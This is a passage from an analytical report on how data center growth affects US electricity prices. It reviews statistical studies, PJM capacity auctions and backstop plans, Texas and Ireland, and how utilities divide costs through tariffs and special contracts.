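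Alvarez and colleagues' own check supports this. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the coefficient for electricity rates fell from 0.009 to 0.001 and was no longer statistically significant, while the one for house prices fell only from 0.177 to 0.136. The paper is therefore weak evidence that data centers raised rates, though it doesn't prove that they had no effect. Alvarez and colleagues calculated each county's electricity price from utility averages, so two counties with the same utility have the same price even if only one has a data center, and a comparison between them would miss a real increase.

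### Local wholesale prices

Wholesale prices respond faster than retail rates and vary across the grid. In California, the price at each point, or node, combines a grid-wide energy cost, a charge for electricity lost as heat in the wires, and a congestion charge that rises when lines are full. Ryu and Hiatt used data from 2020 to 2025 to compare price changes at nodes where a data center opened nearby with price changes at similar nodes without one.

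The congestion charge rose by $2.30 per MWh in the year after a node's first data center opened, and by $1.45 on average across all openings. The energy component did not change relative to other nodes, but it would not have done so even if data centers had raised it, because California's grid operator sets one energy price for the whole grid. The congestion result is convincing evidence of local strain on the grid, but it could therefore miss most of the effect on the wholesale price.

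Comparing larger areas can capture more of that effect. Ryu and Hiatt studied 55 pricing zones in PJM, Texas and two grids in the central United States, and found that the total wholesale price rose $3.44 per MWh in the year after data centers opened. The energy component rose $5.43. NCEA says congestion and losses stayed close to zero, but the components have to add up to the total, so congestion and losses together must have fallen by about $2. The data are probably too noisy to measure each component well.

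An increase of $3.44 per MWh is about 7% of the 2025 average wholesale price. It can't apply to every new data center, since ten openings in one zone would add $34 to a price of about $47. The estimate may reflect the largest sites, or other changes that happened at the same time. If utilities passed on the whole $3.44, the average retail price would rise by about 2.5%, close to the 2.7% that Meeks and colleagues found. But this match may be a coincidence, because long-term contracts and slow rate changes usually prevent utilities from passing on the full amount within a year. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) also suggests, based on simulations, that data centers have raised wholesale prices, but it describes the effect on customers' bills as theoretically ambiguous.

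### Why the answers differ

| Study | Places compared | Period | Measure of growth | Estimated effect on retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | States | 2019–2024 | All electricity sales | −0.6 cents per kWh for 10% more sales |
| Watten and colleagues | States | 2015–2024 | Data center capacity added | −2.4% per doubling, households |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities | 2010–2024 | Arrival of data centers | +2.7% overall, +2.1% households |
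| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities | 2015–2025 | Data center capacity | +0.6% per doubling, households |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties | – | First data center | About +5% in some counties |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties | 1995–2020 | Data center revenue | Positive, but near zero within states |

The two estimates below zero come from comparing states, while the studies of utilities and counties mostly found increases. Both could be correct. A utility that builds a substation for a data center may have to raise its own rates, while the state average falls because other utilities sell more power from existing plants. But states differ in many ways that are hard to control for, and these studies include only 48 of them.

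All of these methods measure how much more rates rose in one place than in another, so they miss anything that raises rates everywhere. If orders for data centers make transformers, turbines or natural gas more expensive across the country, comparing states won't show it. These comparisons can also miss part of the increase when data centers in one state raise rates in others that share its wholesale market. Watten and colleagues tried to measure spillovers from neighboring states, but the highway plan hardly predicts neighbors' data centers (*F* of 0.7), so the result is uninformative.

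Data centers have changed. In a study that ends in 2020, most were built for websites, corporate computing and cloud storage, and the first one in a county may have drawn only a few megawatts. Studies that measure the effect of a data center's arrival count it the same as a campus that draws hundreds. Cryptocurrency mines may be a better guide to the effect of a large load that runs constantly. Kay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Benetton and colleagues that found mining raised retail prices and local governments recovered only part of the cost. But miners can leave quickly if power becomes expensive, so they are riskier customers to build for than data centers full of costly chips.

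Estimates could be higher or lower depending on how long a study gives rates to adjust. As a data center reaches full use, the utility spreads its fixed costs over more sales, which would lower rates over several years. But regulators also add the cost of new plants and lines to rates gradually, which would raise them. Watten and colleagues find savings that grow with time. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the county study, Alvarez and colleagues find price increases that emerge later.

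Evidence on power plant construction doesn't settle how data centers affect electricity rates. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) estimates that a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area leads to about 3 MW of new generating capacity. The result is similar when the study relates new capacity to earlier data center growth. This suggests that power plants follow data centers, although developers may also choose areas where they expect new plants. An ordinary data center draws 10 to 25 MW, so most of the power presumably came from existing plants or from elsewhere on the grid.

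Although the studies disagree, their estimates suggest that data centers explain only a small part of the past rise in household electricity prices. Nominal household prices rose 27% between 2019 and 2024. Meeks and colleagues estimate that the arrival of data centers raised a utility's household rates by 2.1%, which would be less than a tenth of that increase. Even the 5% rise in some of Yue and Zeng's counties would be less than a fifth. Data centers may have mattered more in a few places, but they were probably not the main reason the average household's rates rose before 2025.

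### Demand that arrived after 2024

Most of these studies use data that end in 2024 or earlier, before much of the demand from AI had arrived. In Watten and colleagues' data, companies added 21.3 GW of data center capacity in the ten years to 2024, and never more than 6.2 GW in one year. EPRI expects data centers' share of US electricity to rise from about 4.5% in 2024 to between 9% and 17% in 2030. Using the studies' estimates to forecast prices in 2030 therefore means applying them to a share two to four times as large as in 2024.

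A regression coefficient also depends on the cost of supply when the data were collected. The 6.3 cents per kWh implied by the state comparison reflects years when most regions had spare capacity. Wiser and colleagues note that growth in those years was modest outside about ten states and that supply was adequate, and they warn that the pattern may not last. Data from 2015 to 2024 cannot show when rising supply costs will change the sign of the effect in a particular state.

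Rates in 2024 also left out costs that utilities had already incurred or were about to incur. A data center that opened in 2023 contributes at most two years of data, while customers will spend decades paying for a power line built to serve it. In 2025, investor-owned utilities asked regulators for larger rate increases than they had in decades, and regulators have recently approved a fairly high share of such requests. Much of the requested money is for replacing old equipment and protecting it from storms, so the requests don't measure the cost of serving data centers.

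The few results that include 2025 are mixed. Average prices rose faster than inflation that year, but Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute this to several regional factors rather than to demand growth alone. Ryu and Hiatt, whose data run through 2025, find only a small effect on household rates. NCEA expects larger effects as reserve margins shrink, particularly in PJM and the central states. If so, rates over the next few years should rise first where spare capacity has already run out and customers buy power at market prices.

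## Prices and new supply in strained markets: PJM, Texas and Ireland

PJM's capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 for 2025/26, and it has been at least $325 in every auction since. Customers did not begin paying the higher price until June 2025, so studies of retail rates that end in 2024 do not include its effect. Texas and Ireland have also added many data centers, but under very different rules.

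### How PJM sets a capacity price

In PJM's capacity auction, plant owners offer to be available for one year, starting in June, and name a price. PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest to form a supply curve. It also draws a demand curve on behalf of customers, who do not bid. Every plant whose offer PJM accepts receives the price at which the two curves cross.

PJM builds the demand curve around the amount of capacity it thinks the region needs:

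requirement = forecast peak × (1 + *m*) × *a*

Here *m* is the reserve margin and *a* is the average share of a plant's full capacity that PJM expects to rely on when the grid is most strained. For 2028/29, PJM forecast a peak of 165,954 MW and wanted a margin of 20%, enough to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. With *a* at about 0.78, the requirement was 156,013 MW.

The height of the curve depends on what a new power plant costs. According to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), PJM normally takes 115% of the yearly cost of a reference plant and subtracts 75% of what the plant would earn from selling energy and related services. If the result is less than 20% of the plant's cost, PJM uses 20% of the cost instead. The curve slopes downward, so the price falls as capacity becomes more plentiful.

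Small shifts in demand can change the price a lot because nearly all existing plants are already in the auction and few new ones can join at short notice. If PJM buys 135,000 MW, a $100 price increase costs $4.9 billion a year, even if it brings in no new plants.

### Prices and shortfalls since 2024/25

PJM names each auction after the year when plants have to be available, not the year when the auction is held. Most of these figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

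| Delivery year | Auction held | Price, $ per MW-day | Special cap | Reserve margin, target / bought | Compared with requirement, MW | New capacity, MW | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | 28.92 | none | 17.7% / 20.4% | surplus | – | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | 269.92 | none | 17.8% / 18.5% | surplus | – | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | 329.17 | 329.17 | 18.6% / 18.9% | +139 | nearly 2,700 | 16.1 |
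| 2027/28 | December 2025 | 333.44 | 333.44 | 20.0% / 14.9% | −6,517 | 774 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | 325.00 | 325.00 | 20.0% / 14.7% | −6,831 | 525 | 16.4 |

New capacity includes upgrades to existing plants. For 2026/27, PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculates a shortfall of about 210 MW instead of a small surplus (Utility Dive, 2026). PJM first put the 2027/28 shortfall at 6,623 MW, then subtracted 106.5 MW for customers who had agreed to cut their use when prices are high. A shortfall leaves PJM with less in reserve for extreme weather and breakdowns, but it doesn't mean there will be blackouts.

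The price for 2024/25 was unusually low, so it is a misleading starting point. Capacity for 2018/19 cost $165 per megawatt-day and $10.9 billion in total. The total for 2028/29 is about 50% higher than that, before adjusting for inflation, but more than seven times the total for 2024/25. Some of the increase after 2024/25 also came from the return of Dominion, the utility that serves most of Northern Virginia's data centers, after three years of arranging its own capacity outside the auction.

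### Rerunning the auctions without data centers

The monitor estimates the effect of data centers by subtracting their demand from PJM's forecast, keeping every plant's offer the same, and working out where the supply and demand curves would have crossed. The effect is the resulting difference in suppliers' revenue. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put it at $23.1 billion for the three auctions up to 2027/28. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, later told Utility Dive that the July 2026 auction had added $6.3 billion, for a total of $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

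| Delivery year | Total, $ billion | Due to data centers, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |
| All four | 63.6 | 29.4 | 46% |

The monitor's annual report gives larger percentages for the same results. It describes the $7.3 billion for 2026/27 as an 82% increase because it compares that amount with what capacity would have cost without data centers.

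Data centers' share of the cost can fall even if they matter as much as before. The price cap has held down the actual cost since 2026/27, which limits how much of that cost a rerun without data centers can remove. The cost without data centers has also risen. Assuming PJM would have bought about the same amount of capacity, the remaining revenue implies a price of roughly $108 for 2025/26 and $200 for 2028/29. Capacity would therefore have become several times more expensive than in 2024/25 even without data centers.

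The monitor attributes $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to data centers that developers had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

The reruns hold plant owners' offers fixed, so they leave out how owners would have responded to lower prices. Without data centers, prices would have been lower for years, and owners would probably have closed more old plants. Households also don't pay the full $29.4 billion. Data centers pay part of it, and some utilities own plants or hold long-term contracts that protect their customers from the auction price.

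### Other causes, and why they overlap

PJM changed how it rates power plants just as prices jumped. Until 2024/25, it mostly reduced a plant's rated capacity by its average breakdown rate. Since 2025/26, it has estimated how much each type of plant would contribute at the riskiest times, such as very cold mornings when gas plants fail together. Owners offered 11% more installed capacity for 2025/26 than for the year before, partly because Dominion had returned, but under the new ratings the capacity that counted was 9% lower. That drop overstates the effect on the price, because PJM also uses the ratings to calculate how much capacity it requires, which cancels out part of the change.

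Market rules also affected prices. PJM did not count some plants that it was paying to stay open past their planned retirement, even though they would be available, but it has since begun to include them. In a series of reports, the monitor reran the 2025/26 auction under different rules, and PJM (2024) replied that it did not object to the simulated results. E3 emphasizes that several causes interacted.

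*$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research company SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest claim against PJM. The company's team spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to set its reserves and concluded that PJM undercounts the capacity of existing plants by 3.8 GW. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have protected their plants against freezing since many failed in a December 2022 storm. The team estimates that better modeling would have saved $6.7 billion for 2025/26, with only 14 MW less capacity bought, and $4.9 billion for 2026/27.

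The physical argument is sound, and PJM has gone some way toward crediting plants with more capacity. Gas plants offered 5,550 MW more accredited capacity for 2028/29 than the year before, largely because PJM raised their ratings. But the requirement also rose by 3,613 MW, and the higher ratings account for about two thirds of that increase, so they close less of the gap than they first appear to. The size of the claimed savings is harder to assess because SemiAnalysis sells access to its model.

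The estimates for 2025/26 add up to $16 billion, more than the auction's total cost of $14.7 billion. The monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centers, and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to modeling errors. Both could still be right. In a hypothetical market, capacity costs $50 up to 130 GW and $250 beyond that, and customers need 125 GW. Data centers add 4 GW to demand, and stricter ratings have the same effect as adding another 4 GW. Either one alone would raise demand to 129 GW and leave the price at $50, but together they raise demand to 133 GW and the price to $250. Removing either one returns the price to $50, so rerunning the auction without it makes it look responsible for the whole $200 increase.

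The opposite can happen when the price is at the cap. PJM was 6,831 MW short for 2028/29, so finding another 3.8 GW of existing capacity would probably have left the price at the cap. A rerun without the modeling error would then show no change in price, though removing both the error and some of the data centers could lower the price a lot. Analysts can divide a joint effect by averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be removed, which would assign $100 to each cause in the first example. This is a reasonable convention, but it can't show which cause was responsible.

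### From megawatt-days to cents per kilowatt-hour

What a capacity price adds to a kilowatt-hour depends on how steadily a customer uses power:

cents per kWh = *P* × *k* / (240 × *f*)

*P* is the price in dollars per megawatt-day, *k* is the accredited capacity that PJM requires for each megawatt of peak demand (0.94 for 2028/29), and *f* is the customer's average use divided by its use at the system's peak. The number 240 converts days to hours and dollars per MWh to cents per kWh. The values of *f* below are illustrative.

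| Customer | *f* | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center running steadily | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Average customer | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Household with air conditioning | 0.45 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would therefore pay about $28 a month for capacity in 2028/29, compared with $3 in 2024/25. Based on the monitor's 38% share, data centers would account for about $11 of that, or 1.1 cents per kWh. This is around 6% of the average US household price in 2025, and much larger than the effect most of the statistical studies found in earlier years. These estimates assume that the supplier buys all of the household's capacity at auction and passes on the full cost, which is roughly what happens in restructured states such as New Jersey and Maryland, but not where the local utility owns its plants.

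Energy has contributed more than capacity to PJM's rising wholesale costs. Wholesale power cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, and energy made up 60% of the 2025 total. Based on the shares and growth rates that Utility Dive reports, energy accounts for nearly $14 billion of the increase and capacity for about $8 billion. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, Utility Dive, 2026) puts the total for 2026 so far at $56.7 billion, 46% more than in the same period of 2025.

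### Whether high prices brought new supply

PJM's July 2025 auction attracted nearly 2,700 MW of new plants and upgrades, the most of any auction in the table, and PJM announced that supply was responding to prices. But forecast peak demand had risen by more than 5,400 MW, and the two auctions since have attracted only 774 MW and 525 MW, at about the same price.

The accredited capacity on offer for 2028/29 rose by 3,447 MW, but physical capacity rose by only 528 MW. Most of the rest came from higher ratings and from plants that had not taken part in the previous auction. At $325 per megawatt-day, the 525 MW of new capacity will earn about $62 million of the $16.4 billion that PJM's auction pays in total. The rest may still be useful, since higher payments can persuade owners to keep old plants open, but the total is high for the amount of construction.

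Part of the explanation may be the price cap. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and PJM agreed on a maximum and a minimum price after prices jumped in 2024, and PJM says that a cap below its usual demand curve can reduce investment. When PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price rose to $555 in most of the region and $777 in northern Illinois. The total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only about 77 MW more, so the cap kept out very little capacity in that auction.

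This rerun can't show what the cap does to investment over several years. Plant owners made their offers knowing the cap applied, and PJM says it doesn't know what they would have offered otherwise. The cap was supposed to end after 2027/28, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale markets, approved an extension through 2029/30. A developer deciding whether to build a plant that will run for 30 years can't assume that high prices will be allowed when it opens.

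Short notice is probably a bigger obstacle. PJM normally holds its auctions more than three years ahead, but it held the latest one about 23 months ahead and the one for 2025/26 less than a year ahead. The wait for a gas turbine is five to seven years, so a developer who ordered a gas plant after seeing the July 2024 price could not have had it ready for 2028. Solar farms and batteries are faster to build, but long waits for a grid connection can cancel that advantage.

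The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, which Boswall and colleagues blame for much of the weak response. They criticize PJM for paying new and existing plants the same price, which makes attracting a few new ones extremely expensive. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors have good reason to wait because they don't know how much data center demand will arrive or how PJM will change its rules.

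Large owners may also hold back from building, since new plants would lower their income from old ones. PJM tests whether it could still meet its requirement if any three suppliers were excluded, and the region as a whole failed that test in July 2026. PJM therefore limits what owners can charge for existing plants, but it can't make them build new ones.

Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy concluded that the system doesn't bring in new capacity and warned of an "intervention doom loop" (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026). That may be too pessimistic, because two years of high prices is too short a period to show how much supply will eventually respond, especially when gas plants take longer than that to build.

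### The backstop auction and the next regular one

PJM's rules require a backstop auction, an emergency purchase of capacity, if three regular auctions in a row miss the reserve target by more than one percentage point. The auction for 2028/29 was the second in a row to miss it. Instead of waiting for a third, PJM proposed a one-time auction to buy the missing capacity, about 6,800 MW, under contracts of up to 15 years. It would charge the cost to the areas where large new loads are driving up demand.

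PJM would pay up to an average of $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the price its simulation produced without a cap. At that price, 6,800 MW would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. Boswall and colleagues object that no data center company has committed to paying. PJM can assign the cost to the companies that supply power to each area, but states would then have to make sure those companies recover it from data centers and not from households.

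FERC accepted most of the plan on September 29, 2026, but suspended it for five months because of concerns about who would pay. PJM had intended to start taking offers the next day. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would now take offers from March 1 to 28, 2027, and announce results on May 10. Costs would now depend on how much large-load demand in each area grows between summer 2026 and 2028/29.

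By then the purchase may be much smaller than planned, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think it could shrink to 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That would be a reduction of more than nine tenths in a few months, without anyone building a plant. It would also cast doubt on the July price, since PJM calculated its demand curve from the older, higher forecasts.

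This is the main argument for delaying the next regular auction, which covers 2029/30. PJM has scheduled it for December 9, 2026, with a cap of $337.83 and a forecast peak 3.6% higher than for 2028/29. In November, consumer advocates and the monitor urged PJM to postpone the auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

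PJM's board refused to delay the auction. It argued that a postponement with only days' notice would disrupt the market, that the cap already protects customers, and that buying less capacity could make the grid less reliable. On November 27, advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to intervene, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM's lawyers replied that uncertainty about data centers is no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. As of December 2, the auction was still scheduled, and FERC had not announced a decision.

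The recent forecast cuts make the lawyers' comparison hard to accept. Ordinary demand comes from millions of customers whose individual decisions largely cancel out, while canceling a few data center campuses can remove several gigawatts of forecast demand. Still, leaving out data centers that do open would make the shortage worse, so the advocates' proposal to hold a separate auction for data centers is safer than deleting them from the forecast.

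### Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, so its power plants earn their money by selling energy and reserves. Wholesale prices for these can rise to $5,000 per MWh when supply is short.

Customers on ERCOT, the main Texas grid, used 5% more electricity in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier, and 23% more than in the same months of 2021, according to the EIA. The state's peak solar output has risen by about 26 GW, but this isn't directly comparable with PJM's auction results because PJM rates solar at 12% of its full capacity. At that rating, the Texas increase would count as about 3 GW, while PJM's last three auctions attracted about 4 GW. Texas has still built more for its size, because its grid is about half the size of PJM's and the 3 GW excludes new batteries, but its lead is smaller than in the raw figures.

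Wholesale prices in Texas have been volatile but have not risen steadily with demand. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market, reports average real-time prices of about $26 per MWh in 2020, $168 in 2021, $75 in 2022, $65 in 2023 and a little over $30 in 2024. The 2021 average was high because a February storm froze power plants and gas equipment and kept prices near $9,000 per MWh, the cap at the time, for several days. Customers are still paying off some of the storm's costs. In 2025, prices remained below the national average of $47.

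New solar farms and batteries helped lower Texas power prices after 2023, but gas also became cheaper, and Texas often has more of it than its pipelines can carry away. Prices might well have fallen in 2024 under PJM's rules too. Texas has more sun, more open land and a faster process for connecting plants than PJM, so it is hard to tell from its construction record how well a market works without a capacity auction.

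Texas, like PJM, has had trouble attracting gas plants. The state began offering low-interest loans for them, which suggests legislators did not expect market prices alone to attract enough. Several developers later withdrew, some because they couldn't get equipment in time. Solar panels produce no power before sunrise on a winter morning, and most batteries run for only a few hours, so another long freeze would test the Texas grid harder than recent summers have.

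### Ireland

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. That is almost five times the US share. Most of the data centers are around Dublin, where the grid began to run short of spare capacity several years before PJM's did.

Irish households paid about 37 euro cents per kWh in 2024, compared with an EU average of about 29, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Irish power was already more expensive than average in the second half of 2015, when households paid 24.5 cents and the EU average was 21.1, but the gap has since grown from 16% to about 28%. Data centers may be part of the reason, but Ireland also relies heavily on gas power, so the rise in gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine hit it hard. It also has a small grid with long rural lines and few connections to other countries.

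Ireland also holds capacity auctions and, unlike PJM, offers new plants contracts of up to ten years. Developers still cancelled several hundred megawatts of gas plants after winning contracts, and the state had to arrange temporary emergency generators, which customers pay for through grid charges. Longer contracts, which PJM plans to offer in its backstop auction, therefore can't guarantee that plants will be built on time.

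Ireland has responded by restricting demand. In 2021 the regulator told grid companies to judge new data centers by their location and whether they could generate their own power. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect more of them around Dublin before 2028. A new policy from December 2025 lets data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Despite the earlier restrictions, data centers used 10% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, because companies that already had connections kept adding computers. A freeze on new connections today may therefore have little effect on prices over the next few years.

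### Comparing the three markets

PJM, Texas and Ireland differ in climate, fuel, market rules and grid size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. They also aren't typical, because they attract attention for having so many data centers. The results could be very different for a regulated utility with spare generating capacity.

These cases do provide counterexamples to some general claims. Texas wholesale prices fell sharply in 2024 despite fast demand growth, and two years of high capacity prices in PJM did not produce enough new plants. Neither result is much help in forecasting prices in the mid-2030s. At current waiting times, gas turbines ordered soon after the July 2024 auction would arrive between 2029 and 2031. It won't be clear until then whether PJM's high prices were slow to bring in new supply or failed to do so.

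## Who pays: tariffs, self-supply and flexible use

FERC suspended PJM's backstop auction over the question of who would pay for it. State regulators face the same question whenever they set a utility's rates, and their answer can change household bills even if the total cost of the power system stays the same. Data centers can change that total cost by building their own power plants or using less power when the grid is strained.

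### Dividing a utility's costs

When a state commission divides a utility's approved revenue among customer classes, its guiding principle is cost causation, which means that each class should pay roughly what it costs to serve. This is easy to apply to fuel, because utilities know how many kilowatt-hours each class uses, but much harder to apply to a transmission line that everyone shares.

Suppose a utility needs $500 million a year: $200 million for fuel, $200 million for power plants and transmission lines, and $100 million for local distribution. Its 200,000 households use 2 billion kWh a year, ordinary businesses use another 2 billion, and data centers use 1 billion. When demand peaks at 1,000 MW, households use 500 MW, businesses 350 MW and data centers 150 MW. The table compares three ways of dividing the $500 million among these groups.

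| Rule | Households, $ million | Businesses, $ million | Data centers, $ million | Average household bill per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by kilowatt-hours used | 200 | 200 | 100 | $83 |
| Plants and transmission by share of peak, distribution by use of local lines | 250 | 180 | 70 | $104 |
| Same, but data centers pay for $40 million of plants and lines built for them | 230 | 166 | 104 | $96 |

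The second rule assumes that data centers connect at high voltage and don't use the local network, where households account for 70% of use. It is the worst rule for households, but it reflects a real cost difference, because steady customers on high-voltage lines cost less to serve per kilowatt-hour. The third rule depends on showing that the utility would not have needed the $40 million of plants and lines without the data centers, which is often hard to prove.

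The utility also supplies most of the evidence that commissions rely on. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how utilities prepare the accounts and engineering studies, while industrial customers hire experts to argue for a smaller share of the costs. Consumer advocates often lack the staff to check the figures.

### Special contracts and shared lines

Martin and Peskoe, of Harvard Law School, argue that utilities are making households pay part of the cost of serving data centers. One way is special contracts, which set a price for a single customer. A utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to attract a data center with a price below cost and recover the difference from its other customers in its next rate case. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts and found that commissions frequently approved them in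 short orders with little analysis. Commissions also routinely kept the terms confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the price covered the cost.

Their clearest example of a utility acting on this incentive is Duke Energy, which offered a large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a cheaper supplier. Internal documents that came out in a lawsuit showed that Duke planned to shift the cost to its other customers. That customer was not a data center, and because data center contracts are confidential, it is hard to tell how common this practice is.

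Shared transmission lines are the other main way costs reach other customers, and the evidence for this one is better. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing plant retirements and data center growth, mostly in Virginia. It assigned about 10% of the cost to utilities in Maryland, where households pay an average of 66% of transmission costs, so Maryland households will pay about $330 million, plus financing. PJM reasons that new lines make the whole grid more reliable, which is true to some extent. Martin and Peskoe object that PJM designed its cost-sharing formula for lines that benefit the public broadly.

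Utilities also build lines just to connect individual data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Connection Costs* identifies 130 such projects in seven PJM states in 2024, with a total cost of nearly $4.4 billion. Virginia accounted for $2.0 billion and Ohio for $1.3 billion. Utilities described only six as paid for by the customer. They added the rest, about $4.3 billion, to the transmission costs that all their customers share.

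Customers will pay the $4.3 billion cost of the projects over decades. With an allowed return of 7% and a 40-year life, the projects would add about $410 million to bills in the first full year, before taxes and maintenance. The seven states use roughly 700 TWh a year, so this comes to about 0.06 cents per kWh. Data centers pay part of that through transmission rates.

The cost grows as utilities approve more projects. Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, counts $4.6 billion in 2024 and $3.1 billion in 2025, with eight states now affected. Maryland's consumer advocate has asked FERC to stop charging Marylanders for another $22 billion of regional transmission, which it attributes overwhelmingly to expected data center growth. Together, these costs come to about $30 billion. On the same assumptions as before, that would cost about $2.8 billion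 a year, or 0.35 cents per kilowatt-hour used in PJM, which is about a third of what data centers add to a typical household's capacity costs there.

### Evidence that data centers pay their way

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission examined their effect on rates in 2024. Rinehart (2026), in *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills*, quotes the commission's conclusion that current rates appropriately assign costs to the customers responsible for them, including data centers. But the commission also estimated that growing demand could raise a typical Dominion household's monthly bill by $14 to $37 by 2040, after inflation, and suggested a separate customer class for data centers.

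The audit and the findings on transmission projects conflict less than they seem to. The auditors examined the rates then in force, which included the costs of few of the lines that utilities approved in 2024. They also judged whether the rates followed accepted methods of dividing costs, while Martin and Peskoe mainly argue that those methods are out of date.

Amazon commissioned a study from E3, the consulting firm that also worked on the Virginia audit. According to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, the study found that large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than they cost to serve. A typical 100 MW site paid about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve in 2025, and E3 projects that this surplus will reach $6.1 million by 2030.

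At full power, such a site's electricity would cost about $76 million a year at the average industrial price, so the surplus is around 4% of the bill, or 0.4 cents per kWh. Estimates of the cost of serving one customer are rarely that precise, and a slightly different method could turn the surplus into a loss. The result is good evidence that these sites don't receive a large subsidy, but weak evidence that they make power cheaper for other customers.

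Rinehart concludes that whether households pay for data centers is a policy choice. This is mostly right for the cost of plants and lines that a utility builds, because a commission can decide which customers pay for them. It is less true in a market like PJM's, where new demand raises the price other customers pay for power.

### Promised savings and measured ones

Utilities often tell regulators that data centers will lower household bills. The California utility PG&E estimates that each gigawatt of new data centers would cut bills by 1–2%, because its grid runs at only 45% of capacity on average. Rivera Rivota and colleagues point out that PG&E's full 10 GW pipeline could lower bills by more than 10%. But the savings from each added gigawatt would probably shrink as data centers use up the spare capacity.

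Georgia Power has agreed to use revenue from new large customers to take at least $8.50 a month off household bills from 2029 to 2031. It also plans to spend $16.3 billion on construction to expand its generating capacity by half. If the data centers arrive late, the utility will still have to pay for the plants. Even with the $8.50 reduction, bills could rise for other reasons.

There are few measured savings to compare with these promises. Statistical studies disagree about whether data centers raised or lowered past rates, and most of the effects they found were small. The result is clearer in Oregon, where a 2025 law, the POWER Act, requires utilities to charge customers above 20 MW the true cost of their service. Tom's Hardware reports that Portland General Electric then raised data centers' bills by 30% and cut household rates by 1.3%. A state can therefore move costs back to data centers,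 but household bills may fall only slightly because the savings are spread across many more customers.

### What large-load tariffs require

E3 counts at least 38 new large-load tariffs since 2018, 30 of them introduced in 2025 and 2026. Most are designed to stop other customers from paying for equipment that a data center asked for and then did not use.

| Term | What the data center agrees to | Risk it addresses |
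|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | Pay for most of the capacity it reserved, often 80–90%, even if it uses less | Demand arrives late or falls short of the forecast |
| Contract length | Stay for 10 to 15 years | The customer leaves before paying for the equipment |
| Collateral | Provide a deposit or a guarantee from its parent company | The customer goes bankrupt or abandons the site |
| Exit fee | Pay some of the remaining cost if it leaves early or reserves less | Other customers inherit the cost |

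The terms work best together. A minimum payment is worth little if the customer is a subsidiary with no assets, so utilities also want collateral. Even a long contract usually ends well before the equipment wears out. If a utility spends $100 million on a line and substation that should last 40 years, it still has about $70 million to recover from customers after 12 years. If the data center closes then, the utility has to find another use for the equipment or charge its other customers.

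AEP Ohio, a utility around Columbus, proposed that data centers pay for 90% of their maximum demand for ten years. In 2025 the state commission approved a minimum of 85% for up to 12 years, including a four-year period for building up demand. After the tariff took effect, the data center interest AEP Ohio reported fell from 30 GW to about 13 GW. Some real projects may have gone elsewhere, but many of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative. Discouraging those before anyone builds for them may be the most useful thing these tariffs have done so far. Most of these tariffs are too new for anyone to know how well they work when a large customer leaves.

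These terms do much less about shared costs. In the Ohio case, neighboring utilities objected that if AEP built transmission lines for data centers that never came, PJM's formula would charge part of the cost to customers in other states. Jacobs makes a similar point about Illinois, where the utility ComEd proposed security deposits for data centers. A deposit ensures a data center pays its bill, but if the bill leaves out most of the cost of a new line, households still pay the rest. Microsoft opposed a requirement in Illinois to sign binding commitments.

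### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

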